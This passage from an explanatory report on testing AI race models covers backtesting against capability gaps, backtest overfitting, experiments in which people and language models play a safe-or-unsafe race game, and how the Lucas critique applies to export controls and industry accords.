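When refitting the model, the modeler may change the parameters but not the equations. If the modeler rewrites an equation after seeing the errors for 2024, the 2024 data are no longer a fair test because the modeler used them to build the model.

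The right baseline depends on the quantity being forecast. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so almost any model will beat a no-change forecast of it, and a trend extrapolation is the better comparison. For slower-moving quantities, a no-change forecast can be very hard to beat. A race model also needs a third baseline, the same model with the labs' reactions to each other switched off. If both versions have the same errors, the race mechanism did not make the forecast more accurate.

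Only some outputs have outcomes to compare with:

| Output | Can it be backtested? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap or lag | Yes | Test scores change after the fact |
| Spending on compute | Yes | Some figures are outside estimates |
| Time between major releases | Yes | Analysts disagree on what counts as major |
| Changes in safety commitments | Partly | Few labs, and few changes |
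| Chance of catastrophe | No | No catastrophe has happened |
| Who wins, and when the race ends | No | The race hasn't ended |

Even a precisely defined output may not belong in the upper half of the table. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones. The software worked, but the public data were not enough to identify the rate of progress toward them without strong extra assumptions.

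### A small example with real gaps and an invented model

Epoch AI's capability index has enough data for a small backtest of the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. The gap was 16.5 points when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and about 8 points at the end of that year. It was 8.2 points at the end of 2024 (OpenAI's o1 versus DeepSeek-V3), according to scores Epoch AI published in October 2025, and 7.7 points at the end of 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro versus DeepSeek-V3.2), according to its 2026 scores.

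The trend forecast made at the end of 2023 assumes that the gap keeps halving every nine months. The one made at the end of 2024 extends that year's tiny increase in the gap. The race model's forecasts are invented.

| Forecast | End of 2024 | Error | End of 2025 | Error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Trend | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
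| Race model (invented) | 6.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Outcome | 8.2 | | 7.7 | | |

The invented race model beats the trend baseline, so a paper that used only that baseline could report a success. But the model's average error is about six times that of assuming nothing would change.

The ranking reverses if the output is the lag in months. At the end of 2024 the lag was 3.6 months, because OpenAI's o1-mini had passed DeepSeek-V3's level on September 12. At the end of 2025 it was 8.5 months, counted from the release of OpenAI's o3 in April. A no-change forecast would have missed by 4.9 months, and the invented model would have missed by 1.5 months if it had forecast seven.

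The lag in months more than doubled while the gap in points hardly changed, mainly because o1-mini alone had raised the frontier score by almost 7 points. For any open model that scored within that 7-point range, the lag was counted from the same recent date. A modeler who chose between points and months after seeing the errors could report either a failure or a success.

Year-end snapshots also depend heavily on the exact date. DeepSeek-V3 came out on December 26, 2024. A snapshot taken a week earlier would have shown open models such as Mistral Large 2 about 12 points behind o1, and the no-change forecast would have looked much worse. Averages over several months are more reliable. Epoch AI's average gap was about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025 and 8 points from January to May 2026, so a no-change forecast of the average would have missed by one point.

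### Published tests of related models

There appears to be no published backtest of an AI race model. But researchers have tested models of AI capabilities and timelines, and the designs and mistakes of those tests are useful to anyone planning the first backtest of a race model.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the rolling design. It sorts 38 language models by release date and divides them into four groups of about equal size. It fits each forecasting method to the first group and tests it on the second, then fits it to the first two and tests it on the third, and so on. Each method predicts scores on six benchmarks from either training compute or release date. Some methods first predict an intermediate measure, then use it to predict the benchmark scores. This measure is either Elo, a rating based on which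 model's answers people prefer, or PC-1, a single number that summarizes scores on many benchmarks.

The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The backtest showed that adding Elo as a middle step helped one method and badly hurt the other. Pimpale and colleagues then forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% by January 2026. They based the forecast on release date and Elo because both are public for nearly all frontier models. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the score at the end of 2025 as 81% and reports that respondents to a forecasting survey had predicted 88%. The method's forecast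 was therefore 6 points too high, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. A forecast of no change from 62%, the score Pimpale and colleagues cite for the best public system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have been 19 points too low.

A weaker check is the backcast, which takes a model fitted to today's data and runs it backwards. The modeler has already seen all the data, but a backcast can still expose errors. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, along with a model of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past poorly and implied that AI tools had once slowed AI research.

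AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces this to a bug. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once AI surpassed the programmers. The code multiplied the whole speed by a constant factor at each step, so the speed halfway along was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Going backwards from 1.1, the speed soon fell below 1. The modelers meant to apply the constant factor only to the gain over 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway speed is then 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, and the speed never falls below 1.

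Fixing the bug alone delayed the median forecast by nine months. The modelers admit that they did not run a backcast before publishing, and that they would have found the bug if they had. They also argue against giving backcasts too much weight, because the past data points are few and noisy. Their argument is supported by a version of the model with steady exponential growth, which matched the three earliest data points better with the bug than without it, so a good fit to the past can come from faulty code.

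Another check compares a model's inputs with what happened. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation AGI would need and when developers could afford it, and put AGI in the 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added AI's contribution to its own development, which brought the date forward to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card on Davidson's model and finds that both models were close on spending and chip prices. But they projected that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

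Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when run with the observed rates. That date hasn't been tested, but the comparison shows which input made the forecast wrong. Cotra had said algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on.

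*AI 2027* also includes forecasts about the race. The scenario put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind it in late 2025, but the AI Futures Project later judged that the top American companies were within about two months of each other. The scenario also put China's leading company about six months behind in mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project compares with a measured gap of about seven months. These were real forecasts rather than backtests, but they have no baseline for comparison. The forecast for China was close, but a no-change forecast made in April 2025 might have been just as close.

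### Hindsight that gets into the model

A modeler who freezes the data at a past date still knows what happened afterward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Someone who builds a race model in 2026 with a data cutoff at the end of 2023 knows that reasoning models are coming, and may write equations that allow for a sudden jump in capability, which few modelers would have done in 2023.

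Hindsight can also affect the choice of parameters. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project says that its forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but that one of them saw the output of a simplified model first. Using a language model to help write the code can also introduce hindsight, because the language model's training data may run well past the backtest's cutoff. Gan used Anthropic's Claude for algebra and simulation code, which is harmless in an illustrative model but would need attention in a backtest.

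The choice of questions can also leak hindsight into a backtest. In 2025 OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on rivals' conduct, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A modeler who now asks whether a race model would have predicted weaker commitments has picked that question because the answer is known. A fairer set of questions would also cover commitments that didn't change.

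Scoring rules can also change. The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Taking the mean of the 15 individual predictions instead of averaging over categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%, largely because seven of the 15 were about compute. In August it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, after removing some older predictions. These included the predictions for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench Verified had risen 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. A backtest has to keep old predictions, even if there may be good reasons to drop them from a running estimate of pace.

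Published scores also change. In October 2025 Epoch AI scored the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 at 139.6, and in 2026 it scored the same model at 142.2. GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap between them shrank from 10.4 points to 7.8 without either model changing. A backtest with today's scores gives the modeler information that forecasters didn't have. The modeler should use the scores as first published for fitting, and state in advance which version will count as the outcome.

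### Four years and a handful of labs

A modeler could move the cutoff forward one month at a time from December 2023 to November 2025 and collect 24 one-year forecasts. But neighboring forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, so a single surprise affects many of them. The forecasts cover only two full calendar years, 2024 and 2025, and almost all of 2026.

Adding labs to the backtest provides less information than adding independent cases would, because new chips and methods affect all the labs. If the forecast errors for n labs have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is about as informative as the average for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent labs. For seven labs with a correlation of 0.5, that is 7/4, or fewer than two independent labs.

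Three yearly tests of four outputs would give twelve outcomes, which is very little evidence for testing a complicated model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's newer timelines model uses 33, or almost three for each outcome.

Extra parameters also make comparisons between models harder to interpret. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits separate curves to base models and reasoning, and matches past data better than METR's exponential trend. The paper acknowledges that this comparison isn't rigorous because its model has more parameters. Its model also forecasts a plateau in the near future, while METR's trend forecasts accelerating growth. Testing both on data after a rolling cutoff would be a better comparison than their fit to past data, because it penalizes a flexible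 curve that follows noise.

### Finding a good fit by trying many models

Investors know this problem as backtest overfitting. They often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies from year to year. Over four years, strategies with no real advantage will have measured ratios scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If an investor tries many independent strategies and keeps the best, the expected result is:

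| Worthless strategies tried | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |

A Sharpe ratio above 1 would interest many investors, but the expected ratio for the next year is still zero. Finance researchers therefore use corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, which lowers a result according to how many strategies the investor tried.

The same thing can happen with race models. Suppose a backtest consists of six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap widened in each of three years and whether releases sped up in each. A model with random answers has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. If a modeler tries 100 such variants, the chance that at least one gets all six right is 1 − (63/64)^100, or 79%.

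A modeler can easily reach 100 variants. Five modeling choices with three options each give 243, and about four of those would be perfect by luck. Real variants share assumptions, so they tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it somewhat less likely that any is perfect by luck. But the modeler may not remember every version they tried, and readers usually see only the last.

One protection is to hold back the final year, 2026, until the modeler has chosen a single variant. If 2026 provides two more yes-or-no questions, a variant that fit the earlier years by luck has only a one-in-four chance of passing both. This works only once, because a modeler who adjusts the model after failing and tests it on 2026 again has started to fit that year too.

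### What a first backtest would need

Many existing race models have no dates. The Armstrong model describes one contest with one result, so it can't forecast the gap at the end of 2024. Gan's model has dates, but only for the takeoff period, which falls entirely outside 2022 to 2025. A first backtest would need a model of the present period that produces yearly figures for the gap, spending, releases and some measure of safety conduct.

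The backtest would also need data as they stood at each cutoff. Saved copies of company policies, published accounts and release dates can supply much of this. Capability scores are harder to obtain. For 2023, the modeler would have to rebuild an index from test results that were public by then.

As in a test against patterns, the modeler should publish the outputs, baselines and scoring rule before the first run, and someone else should choose the safety questions. The modeler should also log every variant and report the errors for each.

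## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

A backtest can use only a few labs and years, but an experimenter can run the same race hundreds of times. People play for real money under a race model's rules, and the experimenter checks whether they behave as the model predicts. This tests only whether the model is right about how people respond to its incentives. It can't show that AI companies face those incentives, so a model that passes could still be wrong about AI. Failing is stronger evidence against a model than passing is for it, because a model that fails is wrong about behavior even where its assumptions hold exactly.

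### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han and colleagues' race between safe and unsafe developers into an online two-player game. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earns 1 unit if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whatever the other player chooses, a player earns 1.4 units more in that round by choosing Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race averages nine rounds.

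The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40% chance of losing everything.

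The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives a player's expected earnings, in units, if both players stick to one choice.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival is better. But players can mix their choices, and a player who plays Unsafe just once against a rival who always plays Safe wins the whole prize with little risk.

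### The preregistered hypotheses

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, publicly recording them and the planned analysis before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. Danger may still have some effect, since a sample of this size can't rule out a difference of about six percentage points either way. But the result counts against any model in which players become much more careful as the danger rises.

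The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results. Players in it chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, which suggests that danger does matter when it is low enough. However, this later group also had a different makeup, with South Africans accounting for 67 of the 97 players at 10% and 24 of the 105 at 60%. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

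### The exploratory findings

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The table gives the main coefficients from three regressions. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real association.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Exploratory, with first choice | Exploratory, without first choice | Preregistered model |
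|---|---|---|---|
| Rival was Unsafe last round | 0.607 (0.002) | 0.640 (0.001) | 0.282 (0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (0.048) | −0.238 (0.113) | −0.286 (0.064) |
| Extra effect of each step ahead if the player was Unsafe last round | 0.466 (0.011) | 0.448 (0.016) | 0.350 (0.083) |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by e^0.607, or about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The preregistered model, designed to test risk attitudes, gives a smaller increase, from 50% to 57%. It includes a separate general level of Unsafe choices for each pair of players, so rivals' reactions in the previous round account for less of the similarity between them.

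The effect of falling behind is less robust. In the first column, being one step further ahead lowers a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%, but only if both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the two lower coefficients add up to +0.170, so players who were further ahead chose Unsafe more often. One reason may be that Unsafe choices move a player forward, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

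Falling behind also gives players a financial reason to choose Unsafe. A player who expects to lose earns 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe and will never face the setback. Fear of losing may play a part, but the rules would produce the same behavior without it.

Exploratory findings deserve less weight because researchers choose them after seeing the data, so they can be flukes, like the best of many backtested models. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests. The rival's effect in the first column would still be significant after correcting for twenty tests, since 20 × 0.002 is 0.04, but the effect of position would not be significant after correcting for two.

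Even a strong association here doesn't prove causation, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, because a rival's last choice depends on everything both players did earlier. The finding about rivals is still worth testing in a new sample, because race models disagree about whether other labs would slow down if one did, and the finding is relevant to that question.

### An evolutionary model fitted afterwards

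To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Two of them are always Safe and always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous choice, one after starting Safe and the other after starting Unsafe. In a simulated population, players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. A player with strategy B adopts strategy A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))),

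where f_A and f_B are the two strategies' expected earnings and β measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. Players also sometimes pick a strategy at random.

With β at 2, a strategy that earns 20 units more is almost certain to be copied, and the model predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. Real players' choices did not resemble these predictions. The best fit has β at 0.01 and a 5% rate of random switching. At that β, a strategy that earns 20 units more has only a 55% chance of being copied.

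At that setting, earnings hardly affect behavior. If they had no effect, the four strategies would be equally common on average, and half of all choices would be Unsafe. Noise therefore accounts for much of the model's success in matching rates of 56% to 64%. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing how people played. The fit shows that a few simple rules plus a lot of noise could produce the results, but it doesn't show that people used those rules.

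The one partial exception is the 10% condition, which the researchers added because an updated model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. The uncorrected results went in the predicted direction, which is stronger evidence than a match with data the researchers already had.

### Earlier patent races

Economists have run similar experiments on patent races, in which players pay for research and the first to finish wins a prize. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a well-known theory of such races and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap between players as the theory predicted.

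*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studies races in which small changes in parameters determine whether theory predicts lasting competition or an entrenched leader. Players' strategies were far less sensitive to those changes. Together with the failed prediction of a fall from 98% to 2%, this is a reason to distrust sharp thresholds in race models, such as the hazard levels at which Fudenberg and Koh's firms switch from racing to pacing. Real behavior may change gradually around a threshold, or hardly at all.

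A more recent experiment found much of what its theory predicted. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races and found that tied players tried hardest, leaders less hard, and followers least. Under the theory, a follower two or more points behind should give up, but trailing players still averaged 0.8 to 1.0 on an effort scale from 0 to 2.

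The finding that followers try less seems to conflict with results from the AI race game, where falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices in some situations, and from the disk-drive industry, where trailing firms innovated more. The cost of catching up may explain the difference. A follower in a patent race pays for extra effort and will probably lose anyway, whereas the faster option in the AI race game also earns more in every round.

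### What only an experiment can isolate

In field data, competition and innovation affect each other, so it is hard to tell which is the cause. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning starting positions, so that some pairs started level and others started with one player a step behind. They also varied competition directly. In one condition, level players split the profit a leader would earn, and in the other they earned nothing.

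Stronger competition made players who were tied invest 28% to 35% more and players who were behind invest 20% to 42% less, depending on how long they expected the game to last. Chance decided who started behind, so the response of those players can't be explained by the sort of person who falls behind, an explanation researchers can't rule out with company records.

The AI race experiment only partly shares this advantage. Its players reached their positions through their own choices, so its evidence about falling behind has the same weakness as field data.

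### Language models as players

Language models are much cheaper to test than people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the two-player race and compared them with the human participants. They first reanalyzed the human data and got almost exactly the original coefficients, which confirms the calculations but doesn't replicate the experiment with new people.

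The table shows how often some players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which fact about the race best predicted their later choices.

| Player | Unsafe | Best predictor | Its share of predictive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last choice | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Distance ahead or behind | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice | 51% |
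| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk | 40% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the rival's last choice carried only 7% of the weight in predicting its choices. Similar factors predicted the choices of Claude Sonnet 5 and of people, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe less than half as often. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the humans, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. An analyst who used one model to represent many companies would miss most of this variety.

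The researchers also tested whether a model understood the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up the payoffs for a single round correctly. But it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected earnings 17% of the time. Larger recent models would probably do far better, but the seven models did not take this test, so their choices might reflect misunderstanding as well as strategy.

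The wording of the prompt also strongly affected the models' choices. Qwen's rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%, depending on the story used to present the same game. For GPT-5-nano, raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed the rate by only two percentage points, while changing its assigned personality from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised it by about 50 points. The results of such a race may therefore reflect the prompt more than the incentives.

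Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither language model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence against race models that predict a steady rise, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

For now, language models are most useful for trying out an experiment before paying people to take part. The experimenter should check that the models understand the rules, repeat the race with different wording and report the full range of results.

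### From players to AI companies

Participants in the human experiment received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, so a setback cost them only a few pounds. With more money at stake, people might think harder about a loss or take greater risks for the prize, and the experiment can't show which they would do.

A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, which changes the best strategy. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player who also always plays Unsafe can expect 6.8 units. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and can expect 16.6 units, so losing on purpose is the better strategy. In the Armstrong model, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, so falling behind does not protect a player. The failure of the first hypothesis is therefore weak evidence about how rivals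 respond to a danger they share.

Finally, the players were anonymous individuals who had two minutes for each decision and couldn't talk to each other. AI companies have boards, safety staff and regulators, and can negotiate or make public commitments. These differences might restrain a company that would otherwise copy a reckless rival, but investors and internal competition could make copying more likely.

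The percentages from these experiments therefore shouldn't go into a model of AI companies. Evidence about a mechanism can carry over more easily, if the mechanism still appears when the setting changes. A follow-up experiment could give randomly chosen players a head start, make setbacks hurt both sides and have teams make the decisions. The experimenter could preregister the hypothesis that people copy a rival's risk-taking, and test it by pairing some players with a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random.

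## When the rules change after calibration

Nobody can hold the AI industry's rules fixed the way an experimenter can fix the rules of a race. Between June and November 2026, the US government restricted models and chips, lab leaders called for slower development, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. A race model calibrated on earlier data describes a different regime (a period in which the rules, incentives and technology that shape behavior stay roughly the same). Before using such a model now, an analyst has to work out which of its parameters still hold.

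### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem when they estimated from past data how households and firms behaved, then simulated a new policy as if that behavior would stay the same. In 1976, Robert Lucas pointed out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, expectations and decisions change too, so the estimated relations may no longer hold. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

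One of his examples is the Phillips curve. In the data of the time, output tended to be higher when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could keep output high by accepting more inflation. Lucas explains the pattern with sellers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When that price rises, a seller can't tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are going up, so it produces a little more in case demand has grown. Inflation that sellers expected has no such effect. In simplified form,

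output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation because that has been the average. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above trend. An economist who sees only output and inflation will find that a line with a slope of 0.5 fits the data well, and will predict that permanent 4% inflation keeps output 1% above trend. But people will come to expect 4%, and output will return to trend.

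The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model, it depends on the share of price movement that is specific to single products. If the general price level becomes more erratic, sellers learn to infer less from a rise in their own price. For example, if the two kinds of movement start with equal variance and the variance of the general price level then triples, k falls by half.

Lucas thought the short-term forecasts from such models were good and likely to improve, but he argued that their success was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. By the same reasoning, a race model could pass a backtest on data from 2022 to 2026, forecast next year's capability gap well, and still mislead a government about what an export control would do.

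### The follower equation under new rules

In Gan's follower equation, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply a diffusion rate, δ, of about 13% a month. The rate is 10.6% in Gan's full model, in which research accelerates. δ depends on choices by both sides, such as how much the leader publishes and how hard the follower tries to copy, so it isn't fixed.

The table uses the same follower as before, which is 6 points behind and gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. The leader stops in every row. Under Gan's square-root rule for compute, a follower that lost three quarters of its compute would do its own research half as fast.

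| What changes | Own research, points a month | δ | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 13% | 12 months |
| The leader restricts access, and δ falls to a third | 0.2 | 4.4% | 19 months |
| The same, and the follower doubles its own research | 0.4 | 4.4% | 11.5 months |
| The follower loses three quarters of its compute | 0.1 | 13% | 16.5 months |
| Restricted access and lost compute together | 0.1 | 4.4% | 29 months |

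A leader that restricted access but kept using the old estimate would think it could pause for 12 months when it could pause for 19, and might hurry unnecessarily. But the new estimate is only safe if the follower doesn't respond. If the follower doubles its own research, catch-up takes slightly less time than before the restriction. Lucas's argument applies to the extra research because it is the follower's adaptation to the restriction, while the lower δ was the restriction's purpose.

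The last row shows why adding the estimates for separate policies may not give their combined effect. Restricted access alone adds 7 months and lost compute alone adds between 4 and 5, but together they add 17, because the follower can no longer use compute to substitute for access, or access to substitute for compute.

### Changes in policy

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented and notes that the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive concerned access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable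 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A modeler who had simulated only a loss of foreign access would not have predicted that domestic customers would lose access too.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5. Such a short interruption provides almost no evidence about diffusion. In the example above, cutting δ to a third for 18 days sets the follower back about 0.3 points, well within the uncertainty of more than 2 points in a single score on Epoch AI's index.

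The order may have affected expectations for longer. Lucas uses an investment tax credit to show how much expectations can matter. Economists had estimated the credit's effect by assuming that firms thought it was permanent. If firms instead expect a credit to last about a year and then disappear for about five, they hurry to invest before it ends, and its effect is about 4.5 times as large. AI developers who now expect sudden withdrawals of leading models have a similar reason to act early, for instance by collecting outputs for distillation. Diffusion would then speed up before a restriction and slow down after it, and an analyst who measured it in either period would get an unusual value.

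Another policy affects followers' own research. Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule belongs in the fourth row of the table, though the loss of compute could be much smaller than three quarters. To estimate the loss, a modeler would need to know how much of Chinese labs' compute is rented abroad.

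A policy can also leave the incentive to race unchanged. On September 29, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

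The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's three-lab model each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Even requiring labs to spend 25% of compute on safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance of catastrophe in that model only from 75% to 54%. These results assume the accord doesn't change the prize or the reward for a head start. If audits convinced labs that their rivals were being careful, the accord might affect their speed in ways Gan's model doesn't include.

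### Changes in technology

Parameters can also drift without any change of policy. In a footnote, Lucas mentions technological change that alters what firms can produce. The pace of AI progress is a clear example. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

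If the leader in the example doubles its speed to 2 points a month and the follower's parameters stay the same, the gap grows toward 13.5 points. The lag hardly changes, settling at 6.75 months, because the leader now covers each point in half the time. But catch-up time rises from 12 months to about 17. If AI also doubles the speed of the follower's own research, the lag settles at 6 months and catch-up time returns to 12. The two cases differ by only about three weeks in the lag, which analysts can measure, but by five months in how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up.

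Steady growth in computing power can make an estimate out of date even while neither side advances. In Gan's two-country pause, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year, so inspectors who take ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough when the pause begins but too slow a year later.

### Changes in belief

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for pacing in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in an open letter to back international work on the tools that pacing would require.

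In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing can both last when the hazard is intermediate. A change in what firms expect of each other could then move them from one to the other, even with every parameter unchanged. A modeler who had perfectly measured the hazard, the firms' profits and the speed of safety research could still fail to predict the switch.

It is less clear that beliefs changed. Public support for pacing is easy to give, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. A lab that expected a slowdown would presumably also order fewer chips or delay new data centers, so an analyst could check its contracts for signs that its beliefs had changed.

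### Modeling goals instead of habits

Lucas's remedy was to model the goals and constraints behind people's habits. In the Phillips curve example, he expected that the ease of storing goods and people's willingness to work more now and less later would stay fairly stable. Expected inflation and its variability depend on policy, so the economist has to recalculate them for each new rule.

A race modeler can treat the follower in the same way. Suppose it has a fixed budget for research and copying, and quadrupling spending on either doubles the progress it yields. If the returns are such that research produces the example's 0.2 points a month and copying produces 0.8, a follower that wants to advance as fast as possible will spend 20% of the budget on its own research and 80% on copying.

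Now the leader restricts access, and the same spending on copying yields a third as much as before. The follower does best by raising research to 69% of its budget. It then gains 0.37 points a month from research and 0.17 from copying. If it keeps this split, it catches a leader that has stopped advancing in about 13 months, instead of the 19 that the model with fixed habits predicts. The modeler can calculate this response before anyone has observed one, although the answer depends on the assumed returns.

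The remedy works best for rules that people know and understand. Lucas thought that no model could predict how people would respond to improvised, unannounced measures, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must tell them their plans. The June letter to Anthropic was improvised in this sense. A government may prefer to surprise a rival, but doing so makes the rival's response harder to predict.

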